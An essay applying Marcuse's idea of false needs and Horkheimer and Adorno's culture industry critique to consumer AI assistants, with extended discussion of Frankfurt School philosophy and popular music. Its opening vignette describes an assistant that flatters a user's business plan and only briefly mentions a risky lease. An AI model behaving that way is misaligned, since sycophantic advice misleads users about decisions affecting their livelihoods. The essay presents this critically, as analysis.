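# Marcuse's false needs and the culture industry critique applied to consumer AI assistants

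## Why satisfied users may not settle whether an assistant serves them

"False needs" and the "culture industry" are ideas from twentieth-century German social philosophy. Herbert Marcuse used "false needs" for needs that powerful interests in a society impose on people, who may then take real pleasure in satisfying them. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno used "culture industry" for a commercial system that produces films, songs and magazines together with the public's demand for them. Both ideas challenge the common assumption that a product that pleases its customers must be serving them. The three men had cinema, radio and television in mind. Consumer AI assistants such as ChatGPT raise the same doubt, because people now take advice from them, and people's judgements of that advice help shape later advice.

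Ruth, an invented user, manages a dental practice and wants to open a garden centre. She pastes her plan into an assistant, which calls it well thought out, praises the location, and mentions near the end that ten years is a long lease for a new business. She enjoys the answer, presses the thumbs-up button, and comes back most evenings. By spring she has stopped asking her brother-in-law, who keeps the books for several small shops and starts every conversation with what is wrong. A year earlier she went to him for that criticism. Now she finds him unhelpful and thinks advice that starts with objections is bad advice. When the company sends a survey, she sincerely rates the assistant five out of five.

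Sycophancy is researchers' term for an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In Ruth's case, her standard also moved. A rating measures how well an answer fits the rater's taste. That fit can improve because the answers move closer to what she wants or because what she wants moves closer to the answers. Similarly, a shoe that pinched in January may feel fine in June because the shoe stretched or because the foot hardened. The wearer can truthfully call it comfortable in either case, so someone has to look at the foot to find out which happened. Ruth's five out of five is good evidence of fit, but the company can't tell from that number alone whether its assistant met the taste she arrived with or helped form the one she has now.

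The fact that a product shaped the tastes behind its own rating proves nothing against it, since good teaching changes people's tastes too. A cookery student ends a course liking bitter leaves she would once have sent back. She judges the course with the palate it gave her, and nobody thinks the school cheated her. But the product's influence on taste does mean that anyone who wants to know whether it is good needs evidence besides the rating.

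### What the assistants are, and how many people use them

A consumer AI assistant is a conversational system that a company builds on a language model and offers to the public for advice, writing, search, companionship or errands. A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. This learning does not by itself make the model respond like a helpful adviser, so companies train it further, in part by collecting people's judgements of which answers are better and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People's approval therefore helps shape the assistant as well as measure the finished product.

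Consumer AI assistants have a very large audience. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to CTV News. Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800m weekly active users* (2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the figure of 800 million that October. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion weekly users, and Engadget's live report of the event, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), says Altman gave that figure for ChatGPT in particular. That is 50% more in about a year, and roughly one in seven people alive if each counted user is a separate person. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they cover only its users.

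When the count stood at 900 million, OpenAI wrote that its growth numbers showed AI "becoming part of everyday life". That is fair as a remark about habit, but people's weekly return to a product may not show that it does them good. OpenAI also has a financial interest in what people choose while they use the product. The same announcement reports that an advertising pilot passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes helping people decide what to buy and where to go, with clearly labelled advertising at the point of decision, and sets the rule that whatever does not add value does not belong. The rule is sensible, but applying it depends on how the company finds out whether something added value. If it goes by use and approval, the problem in Ruth's case recurs, this time with an advertiser involved.

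### The question that Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse asked

Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse all belonged to the Institute for Social Research, a Marxist research centre that opened in Frankfurt in 1923 and gave the "Frankfurt School" its name. Horkheimer (1895–1973) became its director in 1930 and wanted its philosophers to work with psychology, economics and the study of culture; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) traces this programme to his inaugural lecture. Adorno (1903–1969) was a philosopher who wrote a great deal about music. Marcuse (1898–1979) had studied under Martin Heidegger and joined the Institute as the Nazis were coming to power, so he never worked in Frankfurt. After the Nazis closed the Institute, Horkheimer re-established it at Columbia University in New York in 1934. He and Adorno moved to Los Angeles in 1941, where they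 completed *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which includes the chapter on the culture industry. They circulated it in 1944 and published it in 1947. Adorno returned to Frankfurt in 1949, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, and took over the Institute from Horkheimer in 1958. Marcuse stayed in America, where he worked for the wartime Office of Strategic Services and then taught at Brandeis and in San Diego. His *One-Dimensional Man*, which contains the passage on false needs, came out in 1964.

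Karl Marx had expected exploited workers to overturn capitalism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, German workers in the 1930s showed no revolutionary consciousness, and under economic crisis and mass unemployment they soon embraced fascist politics. Marx's economics did not explain why people would back an order that harms them, so the Institute's members turned to Sigmund Freud. In 1936 one of them, Erich Fromm, was writing about the pleasure that some people take in obedience. The question changed in America, where the critics saw consumers who had cars and television sets, voted freely and on the whole did not want things to be different. Marcuse called their condition a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse* interprets this to mean that people freely accept their own oppression.

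Marcuse comes closest to describing Ruth in an earlier book, *Eros and Civilization* (1955), where he writes of the individual under capitalism that "he desires what he is supposed to desire". Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher, later complained that Marcuse overemphasized repression, as though power only blocked and forbade. Foucault thought power is strong because it produces desires and knowledge. His terms fit Ruth's story better, since she lost her taste for her brother-in-law without anyone keeping her from him. The two men's views are closer, however, when Marcuse turns from repressed instincts to the needs that a society supplies.

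### Ideology and false consciousness

Marxists commonly use the word "ideology" for ideas that help to hold a social order in place, often by making an arrangement that some people set up and profit from look inevitable. Marcuse's own example was the belief in scarcity. He thought it survived because it kept people working, even though advanced industrial societies already produced enough for everyone to live well on much less work. That belief is also false, and many readers of Marx take error to be part of the definition of ideology. In *The Real World of Ideology*, McCarney (1980) disagrees. He argues that for Marx, ideas are ideological because of the part they play in the class struggle, whether or not they are true or well founded. McCarney admits that he is arguing against an established tradition, but his point is useful here whether or not he is right about Marx. A company's claim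 that users love its assistant may be entirely true and can still be ideological if the company uses it to end the discussion.

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator. In an 1893 letter to the historian Franz Mehring (*Marx-Engels Correspondence 1893*), Engels describes ideology as something a thinker carries out consciously but "with a false consciousness". The thinker does not know his real motives and imagines others in their place. Later writers stretched the phrase to cover anyone who misunderstands their own social position in a way that helps keep them in it. Engels's narrower version is more useful for understanding Ruth. If asked why she trusts the assistant, she would say that its advice is sound, but part of the real reason, in the story as told, is that its advice is pleasant. She is mistaken about why she approves, but not about whether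 she approves or how much she enjoys those evenings. Engels's version doesn't imply that contented people are secretly miserable, though people often hear the charge of false consciousness that way.

The philosopher Raymond Geuss, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called a society of "happy slaves" a nightmare, but not a realistic picture of any society possible when he wrote in 1981. If he is right, distorted judgement is usually partial, and people keep some means of noticing it. Ruth still has her brother-in-law's number, and one bad season might be enough to make her call him. Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, argues by contrast that AI is carrying people beyond false consciousness into a "post-consciousness", in which the boundary between a person's own consciousness and a synthetic one becomes porous. On that view, it would be hard to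 say whose taste Ruth's rating expresses. But Berry argues largely from theory, and his illustrations, such as music that software composes and automated accounts then "listen" to for the royalties, are far from being evidence about people who ask for advice. Geuss's more modest assumption is the better place to start, if only because it leaves researchers something to investigate.

### Want, need, satisfaction and well-being

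Ordinary speech lets these four words slide into one another, and a good deal of confusion about Marcuse comes from letting them.

A *want* is anything a person desires or would choose, regardless of the desire's source or consequences. A man on a diet wants a second slice of cake. A *need* is something a person requires, even if she doesn't want it. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure and no symptoms needs tablets that she would rather not take. (Marcuse also uses "need" for strongly felt wants that a society has formed, so he can call a need false without contradiction.) *Satisfaction* is being pleased with how something went. A diner who liked his meal is satisfied, whatever the conditions in the kitchen. *Well-being* is how well a life goes for the person living it, usually over a longer period. A nurse who gives up night shifts and starts sleeping properly has more of it, even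 in a week when she complains about the lower pay.

Ruth wants encouragement, but she needs to hear about the lease early and plainly. She is satisfied, yet her well-being depends a lot on whether the garden centre survives, which no survey in the spring can measure.

Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in. If it is a balance of pleasure over pain, Ruth's agreeable evenings add to it directly, though several years of worrying about debt would subtract from it. If it is getting what one wants, someone still has to decide whether to count the wants she had last year or the ones she has today.

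### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether assistants change what people like is an empirical question, but a survey of current users cannot answer it. A researcher would need to know what users liked before they started, and what similar people who never used an assistant like now. The people who keep using an assistant may be those who always enjoyed being agreed with, in which case using it has not changed their tastes.

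If tastes do change, we still have to ask whether the new ones are bad for the people who have them. That question is again partly factual (do people like Ruth sign worse leases?) and partly about values, such as how much an evening's encouragement is worth to someone who gets little of it elsewhere. A taste for patient explanation, picked up from the same assistant, might well leave someone better off. A critic who calls a new taste bad must give a standard for that judgment, and critics of the Frankfurt tradition have long doubted that the tradition has one.

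A third question is whether a company can use users' approval to justify how agreeable it makes its assistant. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this one. If an assistant made its users more discerning, that improvement would be the justification, and their approval would be a bonus. If it left their tastes unchanged, approval might still not be enough, because Ruth's bank and her future employees have a stake in her decision and the company does not ask them. Even if the assistant did shape a user's tastes, dismissing an adult's considered opinion of her own life because of where it came from is a serious step.

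Marcuse defines a false need by both its origin and its effect: it is a need that particular social interests impose on a person and that perpetuates "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice".

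## What Marcuse meant by true and false needs

Marcuse states both parts of that definition in one sentence of *One-Dimensional Man*, giving the origin before a colon and the effect after it. The interests he means are "interests in his repression", where "his" refers to the person who has the need. "Interests" are groups with something to gain, such as owners or governments, and "repression" is the restraint of people's drives and wishes, by others or by themselves. Marcuse does not explain whether the words after the colon add a requirement or only describe the same needs by their effects, and the difference is important.

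Marcuse argues that the happiness people get from satisfying a false need does not have to be protected if it keeps them from learning to recognise what is wrong with their society and seeing how they might put it right. He calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness".

The passage therefore contains three conditions: someone with a stake imposed the need, the need keeps toil and misery going, and satisfying it dulls the ability to see and change what is wrong. Marcuse also rules that felt satisfaction doesn't count in the need's favour. The third condition follows an "if", and grammatically it determines when contentment loses its claim to protection, not what makes a need false. A clerk who buys a new suit every season because his firm expects it, and curses the firm each time he pays, may have a false need that doesn't dull his ability to see and change what is wrong. Marcuse doesn't require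 that a false need be enjoyable. He only refuses to accept enjoyment as proof that it is true.

Marcuse could write of "euphoria in unhappiness" without contradiction because he thought happiness was more than a feeling. He had argued this long before in *On Hedonism* (1938), which discusses the Cyrenaics, an ancient Greek school for whom happiness meant having particular pleasures as often as possible, with no pleasure ranking above another. He admired them for defending the individual's bodily enjoyment against philosophers who would sacrifice it to some higher cause, and he agreed that "general happiness apart from the happiness of individuals is a meaningless phrase". But he objected that they accepted people's wants, and the world, as they found them. On their view, someone who has fitted his wants to a bad situation is as happy as anyone can be. Marcuse thought such a person was missing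 what he could have become, even if he never felt the lack, so the euphoric person in the 1964 passage need not be secretly sad.

### Whether a false need requires both a bad origin and a bad function

Marcuse follows his definition with examples of false needs. They include most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun, to behave and consume as advertisements suggest, and to love and hate what others love and hate. How many of these meet the definition depends on how one reads the colon in it.

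A bad origin isn't enough to make a need false. Marcuse says that human needs above the biological level have always been "preconditioned", and that liberation replaces one system of preconditioning with another. If being socially formed made a need false, there would be hardly any true ones. The word "particular" narrows the definition to needs that come from some group's interest rather than society's in general, but a test based on origin alone is still too broad. A soap manufacturer might run a campaign that makes families uneasy about eating with unwashed hands. The company only wants to sell soap, and the unease is new, but fewer children fall ill. By that test, the need to wash would be false, and so would most needs that people learned from someone who profited by them.

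Marcuse's repeated references to imposition suggest that a harmful function alone does not make a need false. If it did, the need to hate what others hate would count as false regardless of who started the hatred. But so would the needs behind a blood feud between two farming families, which perpetuates aggressiveness and misery although no one imposed it for gain. "False" would then simply mean "harmful", and Marcuse would have no reason to mention imposition. He also writes that "external powers over which the individual has no control" determine the content and function of false needs.

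If a need must meet both conditions to be false, the soap and the feud no longer count, which seems right. The list also gets shorter. The need to consume as advertisements suggest stays on it wherever the buying keeps people working longer than they would otherwise choose. The need to relax belongs there only in part, because nobody imposed tiredness on anyone, though someone may have imposed a way of relieving it. Marcuse is more careful a page or two later, where he speaks of kinds of relaxation that soothe and prolong the stupor of unnecessary work. The need to love and hate what others do has to be judged case by case. Hatred that a government stirs up for a war it wants may qualify, while one village's old dislike of the next probably doesn't.

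This is the better reading, and I think the only one that keeps Marcuse's idea distinct. His phrase "interests in his repression" supports it.

A group has an interest in someone's repression if it gains from keeping that person restrained, even if it doesn't wish to hurt anyone. If such a group succeeds, it will implant needs that keep the person toiling, so the parts of Marcuse's definition before and after the colon describe the same needs. The soap manufacturer has no such interest, because it gains from sales and not from holding anybody back.

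Marcuse still assumes too quickly that those who benefit from a need also created it. Landlords profit from their tenants' wish to live near their mothers, but they did nothing to create that wish. A critic therefore has to trace how a need arose as well as show who benefits from it. Marcuse makes this harder when he answers the objection that he overrates the power of the media. He replies that the preconditioning began long before radio and television, and that people come to them already formed. If the process is so old and diffuse, it is difficult to identify whose interest imposed the need. He also offers little evidence. In the book's introduction, he says that he has rarely given specific references, recommends an hour of television or AM radio at a stretch, commercials included, for a couple of days, and describes what he offers as "some hypotheses, nothing more".

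One sentence in the chapter counts against the reading that requires both conditions. Marcuse writes that however much people make such needs their own, the needs remain what they were from the beginning, products of a society whose dominant interest demands repression. This is true of the needs' origin, but their function can change. A retired factory worker whose foremen drilled him into punctuality may now like to be on time for choir practice. His need no longer perpetuates anyone's toil, so if function matters, it is no longer false.

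### Surplus repression

Marcuse's use of the word "repression" draws on an argument in his earlier book, *Eros and Civilization*. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, held that people begin by seeking immediate pleasure, then learn to wait, work and do without because the world does not supply it. He called these the pleasure principle and the reality principle. Civilisation depends on the reality principle, and Freud thought it always requires people to give up a great deal of happiness, because resources are too scarce to satisfy human needs without constant restraint.

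Marcuse accepts that some restraint is unavoidable, but he objects that people have always faced scarcity within some arrangement for sharing out goods and work. Those with power imposed these arrangements, at first by violence and later by subtler means. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of repression. Basic repression is the restraint people need in order to live together in civilisation. Surplus repression is the further restraint a society adds to keep some people in control of others.

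A fishing crew has to get up at four because of the tide, but the tide doesn't require them to stand to attention while the owner eats his breakfast. Marcuse would object to the second demand, but not to the first or to a skipper giving orders in a storm. He distinguishes domination, by which a group keeps itself in a privileged position, from rational authority, which comes from knowledge and extends only to tasks that help everyone. He even thinks that basic repression increases pleasure, because people who can guide their drives can turn blind hunger into an appetite for something in particular.

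Marcuse's examples of surplus repression are the patriarchal family, the hierarchical division of labour and public control over private life. He also discusses smell and taste. Freud thought that humans came to find some smells disgusting after they began to walk upright, which took their noses away from the ground. Marcuse adds that organised domination also discouraged such immediate bodily pleasures, because it depended on using bodies as instruments of labour. This is speculation, and it shows how hard it is to separate surplus repression from basic repression. Marcuse himself says the two have been "inextricably intertwined" throughout history, so there is no society in which one could observe basic repression alone.

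*Eros and Civilization* (1955) mostly describes what people have to give up, while *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) describes what they receive. A society that can produce plenty no longer needs the threat of hunger to keep people working long hours if it can give them wants that only long hours will pay for. Both books make the same underlying complaint. The first describes people who punish themselves by outdated rules, and the second describes needs that prolong "obsolete forms of the struggle for existence".

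### Vital needs and standards that change with history

Marcuse says that only vital needs have an unqualified claim to satisfaction, and he names food, clothing and lodging "at the attainable level of culture". That phrase ties the standard to what a society can provide rather than to bare survival. A dry room with a stove may have been good lodging for a seventeenth-century weaver, but a tap in the yard does not meet a vital need in a city that could easily plumb every flat.

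A need can be non-vital without being false. Someone's need for string quartets, or for an hour's gossip with the neighbours, has no unqualified claim to be met, so other people's hunger comes before it, but nothing in the definition makes it false. Marcuse says that meeting vital needs makes it possible to meet all the others, including the "sublimated" ones, in which people redirect their drives into things like art and thought.

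Marcuse proposes judging these other needs by standards of priority, which refer to the best possible development of all individuals, given the best possible use of a society's material and intellectual resources. The standards are historical because resources and knowledge change. A twelve-hour shift might have been unavoidable in a poor country with hand looms, but may be pointless in a factory whose machines could do the same work in five hours. Yet Marcuse also calls the standards objective, because anyone can investigate what resources a society has and how much drudgery it could spare people. If the factory could spare its workers the long shift, the shift is unnecessary even if everyone there believes otherwise.

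Marcuse explains in the introduction that this rests on two value judgments, which any critical theory of society must make. The first is that human life is worth living, or can and ought to be made so. He admits that someone can reject this without contradiction, but thinks that doing so means giving up on social theory. The second is that a given society has specific possibilities for improving life. These must be within that society's reach, so a critic can't condemn a medieval town for lacking antibiotics. Marcuse wants critics to demonstrate both judgments empirically, though it is easier to imagine how they could show that a society has such possibilities than that life is worth living.

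Marcuse's standard is most objective when applied to hunger and avoidable toil. An economist could estimate how many hours a country would have to work to feed, clothe and house everyone, but could not calculate whether people should spend the hours they save on choir practice or on television, because "optimal development" cannot be measured the way tonnes of wheat can. The standard is much less objective when applied to fun and relaxation, which head his list of false needs, so the charge that he is arbitrary is strongest there.

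### Who decides

Marcuse writes that individuals must say which needs are true and which are false, "but only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. While others manipulate them, down to their instincts, their answer is not their own. But he also writes that no tribunal can justly claim the right to decide which needs people should develop and satisfy, and he calls any such tribunal "reprehensible".

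On Marcuse's account, nobody can yet judge which needs are false, because the people entitled to judge are not yet free enough to do it and nobody may do it for them. This raises the question of how he can list false needs in the same chapter. The best defence is that he rules out deciding for other people what they may want, but not arguing with them about it. A doctor can likewise tell a man that his shoes are ruining his feet without taking them away. Marcuse's diagnosis remains provisional, however, because only those same people, in freer circumstances, could confirm it.

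In the second chapter, Marcuse is tempted by a stronger position, "educational dictatorship", which he traces from Plato to Rousseau. It holds that people kept ignorant by their society cannot free themselves, so someone must force them to be free. He calls this idea easy to ridicule and hard to refute, but he asks who educates the educators and what proof there is that they know what is good. The only excuse he finds for such a dictatorship, which he calls weak, is that its terrible risks may be no worse than those existing societies already run. He opposes it with Karl Marx's principle that workers must liberate themselves, which requires them to be free for their liberation before they are liberated. He recognizes that this is circular but doesn't resolve it.

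### Second nature

In *An Essay on Liberation*, Marcuse (1969) goes further, arguing that imposed needs can become "biological". By this he means that people must satisfy them, can find no adequate substitute, and function badly if they go unmet. He says he assumes nothing about physiology. Cultural needs can "sink down" to this level and form a second nature, and he thinks the need to own, use and constantly replace gadgets has done so.

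If he is right, people who lose the object of a false need will truly suffer, but their suffering will not show that the need was true, just as enjoyment did not in his 1964 account. A need can also become second nature without being false. Marcuse says this could happen to a need for freedom or beauty, and he hopes for people who would recoil from cruelty as they now recoil from a bad smell. He gives no evidence that gadgets have no adequate substitute, although someone could investigate this by watching whether people who go without one stay distressed or soon find something else to do.

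If people cannot reject the system without rejecting their own needs, liberation would go against the will of most of them, which troubled Marcuse. He asks whether domination stops being domination once comforts make up for it and nobody suffers from it. If the answer is yes, any oppression that keeps people calm and content is justified. If it is no, the individual is no longer the judge of his own happiness. Marcuse leans towards "no", since he later argues that happiness is an objective condition. This seems to conflict with his earlier promise that individuals would have the last word, but he made that promise only to free individuals.

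*An Essay on Liberation* also makes clear that Marcuse did not consider consumer goods repressive in themselves, which is a common misunderstanding. He writes that "Not the automobile is repressive", nor the television set, nor the household gadget as such. He objects to cars and gadgets that companies make for profit and that have become part of their owner's own existence, so that he has to buy part of himself on the market. A list of what a person buys is therefore not enough to tell which of their needs are false.

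### Mistaken wants, addictions and adaptive preferences

A mistaken want goes away when the person learns the facts about the object, but a false need can persist however much they learn about it. A woman who wants to stay dry may buy a coat labelled waterproof, then stop wanting it when it leaks in the first shower. A man may know exactly what his car costs, how long it will last and how the manufacturer persuaded him to buy it, and still feel that he can't be seen in last year's model. On Marcuse's account, he fails to understand the society that makes last year's model shameful. The two can occur together, as when someone buys a slimming pill that doesn't work after years of advertisements have taught her to dislike her body.

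Addiction can differ from a false need in Marcuse's sense, though it looks closer to what he had in mind, particularly in 1969, when he defined a biological need in a way that would fit a drinker in withdrawal quite well. A man who distils his own plum brandy and cannot get through a morning without it has a need that no social interest imposed. He may also hate it, whereas the people in *One-Dimensional Man* typically approve of their needs and recognise themselves in them. Recovery differs too. A drinker who gets through withdrawal returns to a neighbourhood where most people don't drink in the morning. Someone who gives up a need of Marcuse's kind still lives among people who have it, with an employer and local shops that take it for granted. Smoking can be both kinds of need, since smokers are addicted to nicotine and tobacco companies worked hard to recruit them.

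An adaptive preference forms when someone wants less because less is available. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A woman who grew up where girls could not go to school, and who says that she never cared for books, may have adapted in the same way. Adaptive preferences can form without anyone profiting from them or even knowing about them. With false needs, by contrast, people usually come to want more of what someone is selling.

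Marcuse also describes wants that shrink. He says that advanced industrial society suffocates the needs that demand liberation. In *An Essay on Liberation* he quotes the microbiologist René Dubos on the human longing for quiet, privacy, independence and open space, and adds that capitalist progress reduces both the open space and the longing for it. This is an adaptive preference, though Marcuse doesn't use the term. It helps explain why a false need is hard to give up, since the new want may have replaced something the person no longer misses. One way to look for an adaptive preference is to make the missing thing available and see whether people start to want it again. Offering more varieties of what is already on sale would reveal little. Marcuse similarly says that freedom depends less on the range of choice than on what people can choose and what they do choose.

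### A commuter, two hi-fi owners and a holidaymaker

Suppose a nurse lives eleven miles from her hospital, in a suburb designed for cars, where no bus runs at six in the morning. Without a car she would lose the job that pays for her food and rent. Suppose also that car dealers on the council pushed the plan through and blocked a bus route because they gained from residents having no other way to travel, and that she works an extra shift each week to pay for her car. Her need for a car then meets the conditions of origin and function. It does not meet the blocking condition, since she complains about the missing bus and feels no euphoria when she drives. Taken literally, the definition makes her need false, even though she is right that she requires a car.

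The definition needs amending here because, given the suburb, the nurse's need for the car serves a vital need. The critic's proper target is the suburb. Marcuse asks whether anyone can distinguish the automobile as a nuisance from the automobile as a convenience. In the nurse's case, we could learn a good deal by opening a tram line. If she sold the car within the month, she had only needed a way to get to work. If she kept working extra shifts to pay for it because taking the tram felt like a loss of status, Marcuse's diagnosis would begin to fit her.

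Marcuse lists the hi-fi set among the things in which people "find their soul", along with the car, the split-level home and the kitchen equipment. One owner bought his set twenty years ago after seeing an advertisement, and listens to Schubert on it most evenings. The advertisement may have created the want, but the want doesn't keep anyone toiling, so it isn't false. Another owner replaces his amplifier every year, works Saturdays to afford it and feels shabby when a newer model comes out. His need does prolong his toil, and the manufacturer gains from his never being content with what he has. Marcuse's phrase about the soul doesn't distinguish the two men, because the Schubert listener may be the more attached to his machine. Nor does such attachment make a need false, since a violinist surely finds something of her soul in her violin.

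In a last example, a warehouse worker sees an advertisement for a two-week seaside holiday, goes, and loves it. The advertisement largely determined where he went, but he wanted a rest because his back was tired. Marcuse says that when a worker and his boss visit the same resorts, this shows how widely people share the needs that preserve the existing order, not that classes have disappeared. The boss does still own the warehouse, but their shared liking for the beach is not evidence that anyone imposed it.

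It is harder to decide whether the holiday perpetuates the worker's toil. Sending him back rested for another year of work can't be enough, because sleep also readies him for work, and Marcuse can't have meant that sleep is a false need. The condition makes sense only as a comparison. The holiday perpetuates toil if, without it or with a different kind of rest, people like him would have pressed for shorter hours or lighter work. It might also do the opposite, if he notices at the beach that his back has stopped hurting and joins the union when he gets home. He would have enjoyed the beach just as much in either case, so his enjoyment isn't evidence of which effect the holiday had.

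## What Horkheimer and Adorno claimed about the culture industry

Marcuse's definition starts from a person's need, such as the warehouse worker's need for a holiday. Horkheimer and Adorno started with the companies, asking how firms that make films, radio programmes and magazines come to have a public that wants what they make.

In *The Culture Industry*, a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), Horkheimer and Adorno do not number their claims or argue for them one at a time. In his introduction to Adorno's essay collection of the same title (1991), the philosopher J. M. Bernstein describes this way of writing as deliberately fragmentary, with each of its perspectives something of a caricature. Some of the claims could be true and others false, so a reader has to judge each one separately.

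Horkheimer and Adorno used the phrase "mass culture" in their drafts. In *Culture industry reconsidered* (1991), written in 1963, Adorno explains that they replaced it with "culture industry" so that nobody would think they meant a culture that arises from the people themselves. He says "industry" refers more to the sameness of the products, such as Westerns, and to planned distribution than to factory methods of production.

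### Standardised products

Horkheimer and Adorno claim that anyone can tell from the start of a film how it will end and who will come out well. An experienced listener can guess the rest of a hit song from its first notes, and feels flattered when the guess is right. The details, such as the hero's brief disgrace or the rough treatment of a spoilt heiress, are ready-made and would fit anywhere.

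Adorno, in *On Popular Music* (1941), written with the assistance of George Simpson, had already made this claim more precisely. The chorus of a hit has thirty-two bars and a range of one octave and one note, and the song belongs to a recognised kind, such as the mother song or the lament for a lost girl. Adorno's test is whether a part could be swapped. The beginning of one chorus could replace the beginning of countless others, because the listener supplies the framework automatically. In the introduction to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony, however, the second theme gets its lyrical quality from its contrast with the first, and would mean little by itself. The test does not measure simplicity. Most of Haydn's melodies are easier to follow than the wide leaps of "Deep Purple", and the songwriters of the day used more kinds of chord than the classical composers did.

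Fixed forms are not new, and a songwriting manual that Adorno quotes compares the hit song to the sonnet. Adorno replies that a great composer uses the form for a musical purpose. For the scherzo of his Fifth Symphony, Beethoven borrowed the scheme of the minuet, in which the opening part returns after a contrasting middle. He scored the return so differently that it sounds like a shadow of the opening and builds tension for the finale. Adorno is therefore objecting to frameworks that no detail can affect. But he looks for such effects mostly in what can be written in a score. Someone who loves a record for the way the singer hangs behind the beat would not accept another singer in her place, and Adorno says too little about that kind of listening.

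Car makers standardise to save money. Adorno points out that this can't explain why popular songs were standardised, since songwriting was still a handicraft and an unusual song cost no more to write than a conventional one. He thinks the patterns came from imitation. Hundreds of songs copied one that had succeeded, and large companies later enforced the successful patterns on everything they promoted. He even allows that the demands standardised production fixed in place "originally might have come from the public".

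### The circle of manipulation and retroactive need

The industry's spokesmen said that its standards came from what customers wanted, which was why customers accepted them so readily. Horkheimer and Adorno reply that the result is a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need", in which the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". They do not set out its steps, but their examples suggest how it works. A studio releases many films with the same kind of ending, and people who see them learn to expect it and react automatically. Ticket sales reflect that expectation, and the studio, which distrusts any manuscript without a bestseller behind it, orders another film of the same kind. The need is retroactive because it follows the product, and the studio then cites it as the reason for the product.

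Horkheimer and Adorno do not claim that companies created the demand for amusement from nothing. Amusement is much older than the film business, and they say that film companies reorganised themselves shortly before the First World War by deliberately accepting the public's needs as the box office recorded them. In "Free Time", a 1969 essay, Adorno uses camping as an example. Young people in the old youth movements slept outdoors to get away from their families and from bourgeois convention. The camping industry could not have sold them tents and camper vans without that longing, but it took the longing over, enlarged it and organised it for profit. What people want, Adorno writes, "is forced upon them once again". A want can therefore begin as someone's own, but after companies have repeatedly catered to it and reshaped it, it may be hard to tell whether it still is.

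The music business promoted songs by what it called plugging, which meant repeating a song constantly until it became a hit. Adorno thought that almost any song could succeed if publishers, bands, radio and films promoted it together, provided it had one distinctive feature and was otherwise as conventional as its rivals. Listeners would come to recognise the song, and then accept it because they recognised it.

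Horkheimer and Adorno argue that the public's approval doesn't justify the culture industry. They write that the public's attitude, which "ostensibly and actually" favours the system, is "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". By writing "actually", they concede that people really do approve. The products may even be excellent, but the approval of people who have known little else can't settle whether they are. Adorno had already disagreed with colleagues about this when he worked on an American radio research project. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, he regarded listeners' seemingly spontaneous reactions as preconditioned, and this was one of his main differences with the group. If he was right, a survey of what listeners like partly measures how well the stations have trained them.

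By 1963 Adorno was saying more bluntly that the customer is "not king", despite what the industry would have people believe. He added in the same passage that the industry could hardly exist without adapting to the masses. So the influence runs both ways, though he thought the companies had much more of it.

### The telephone and the radio

Horkheimer and Adorno explain the public's position by comparing the telephone with radio. A telephone subscriber could talk as well as listen, and so could still "play the role of subject", or active participant. Radio turned everyone into a listener to exactly the same programmes, with "no machinery of rejoinder". They call the telephone liberal and radio democratic. They mean "democratic" as a criticism, because radio's listeners are equal in that they all receive the same broadcast and none of them can answer it.

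Horkheimer and Adorno thought it changed little when stations put members of the public on the air. Professionals ran the studio competitions and scouted for talent, and the performers they picked had learned to fit in long before anyone discovered them. Listeners could also switch off, and a sponsor would notice if enough of them did, but the station would learn only that it had lost them, not what they would have liked to hear.

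An AI assistant is more like the telephone than the radio. Ruth can interrupt it, ask what is wrong with her plan and get an answer written for her, so the complaint about radio doesn't apply to her as it stands. Researchers would have to measure whether assistants' answers are nevertheless much alike. But Ruth isn't talking to another subscriber. The company that trained the assistant strongly influences how it responds to her objections, and her reply reaches the company, if at all, as one rating or conversation among millions. Horkheimer and Adorno's remarks about talent scouts fit her better than their remarks about broadcasting, because she is free to speak but someone else decides what happens as a result.

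### Sorted customers and pseudo-individuality

The culture industry's products were not all the same. Studios made expensive A films and cheaper B films, and magazines sold at different prices. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that these differences had less to do with subject matter than with classifying customers. Market researchers marked income groups on their charts as red, green and blue areas, and the industry supplied something for everybody "so that none may escape". Each customer was supposed to choose, as if spontaneously, the product already designed for his type.

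Horkheimer and Adorno also make a claim about perception, which they borrow from Immanuel Kant. Kant held that the mind must bring sensory input under general concepts before it amounts to experience of a thing. He called the step that makes this possible schematism. Horkheimer and Adorno say that the industry's main service to customers is to do their schematising for them. A film usually identifies the villain the moment he appears, so viewers don't have to work out what sort of man he is. Adorno says of popular songs that "the composition hears for the listener". That is an exaggeration, but the effect he describes is familiar. Someone who has cooked from meal kits for years may have no idea what to choose for dinner at a market stall.

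Horkheimer and Adorno call the variety that hides the sameness "pseudo-individuality". Adorno defines the process as giving mass-produced culture "the halo of free choice" while the standard pattern stays in place. His main example is the jazz break, a short passage for a soloist. He argues that the break can only be a disguised cadence, the close of a musical phrase, so the player can decorate it but can't change where it leads. The labels on bands work similarly. A fan has to favour either swing or "sweet" music, either Benny Goodman or Guy Lombardo, and popular music becomes "a multiple-choice questionnaire". A fan who picks swing makes a real choice, but has no say in what the options are.

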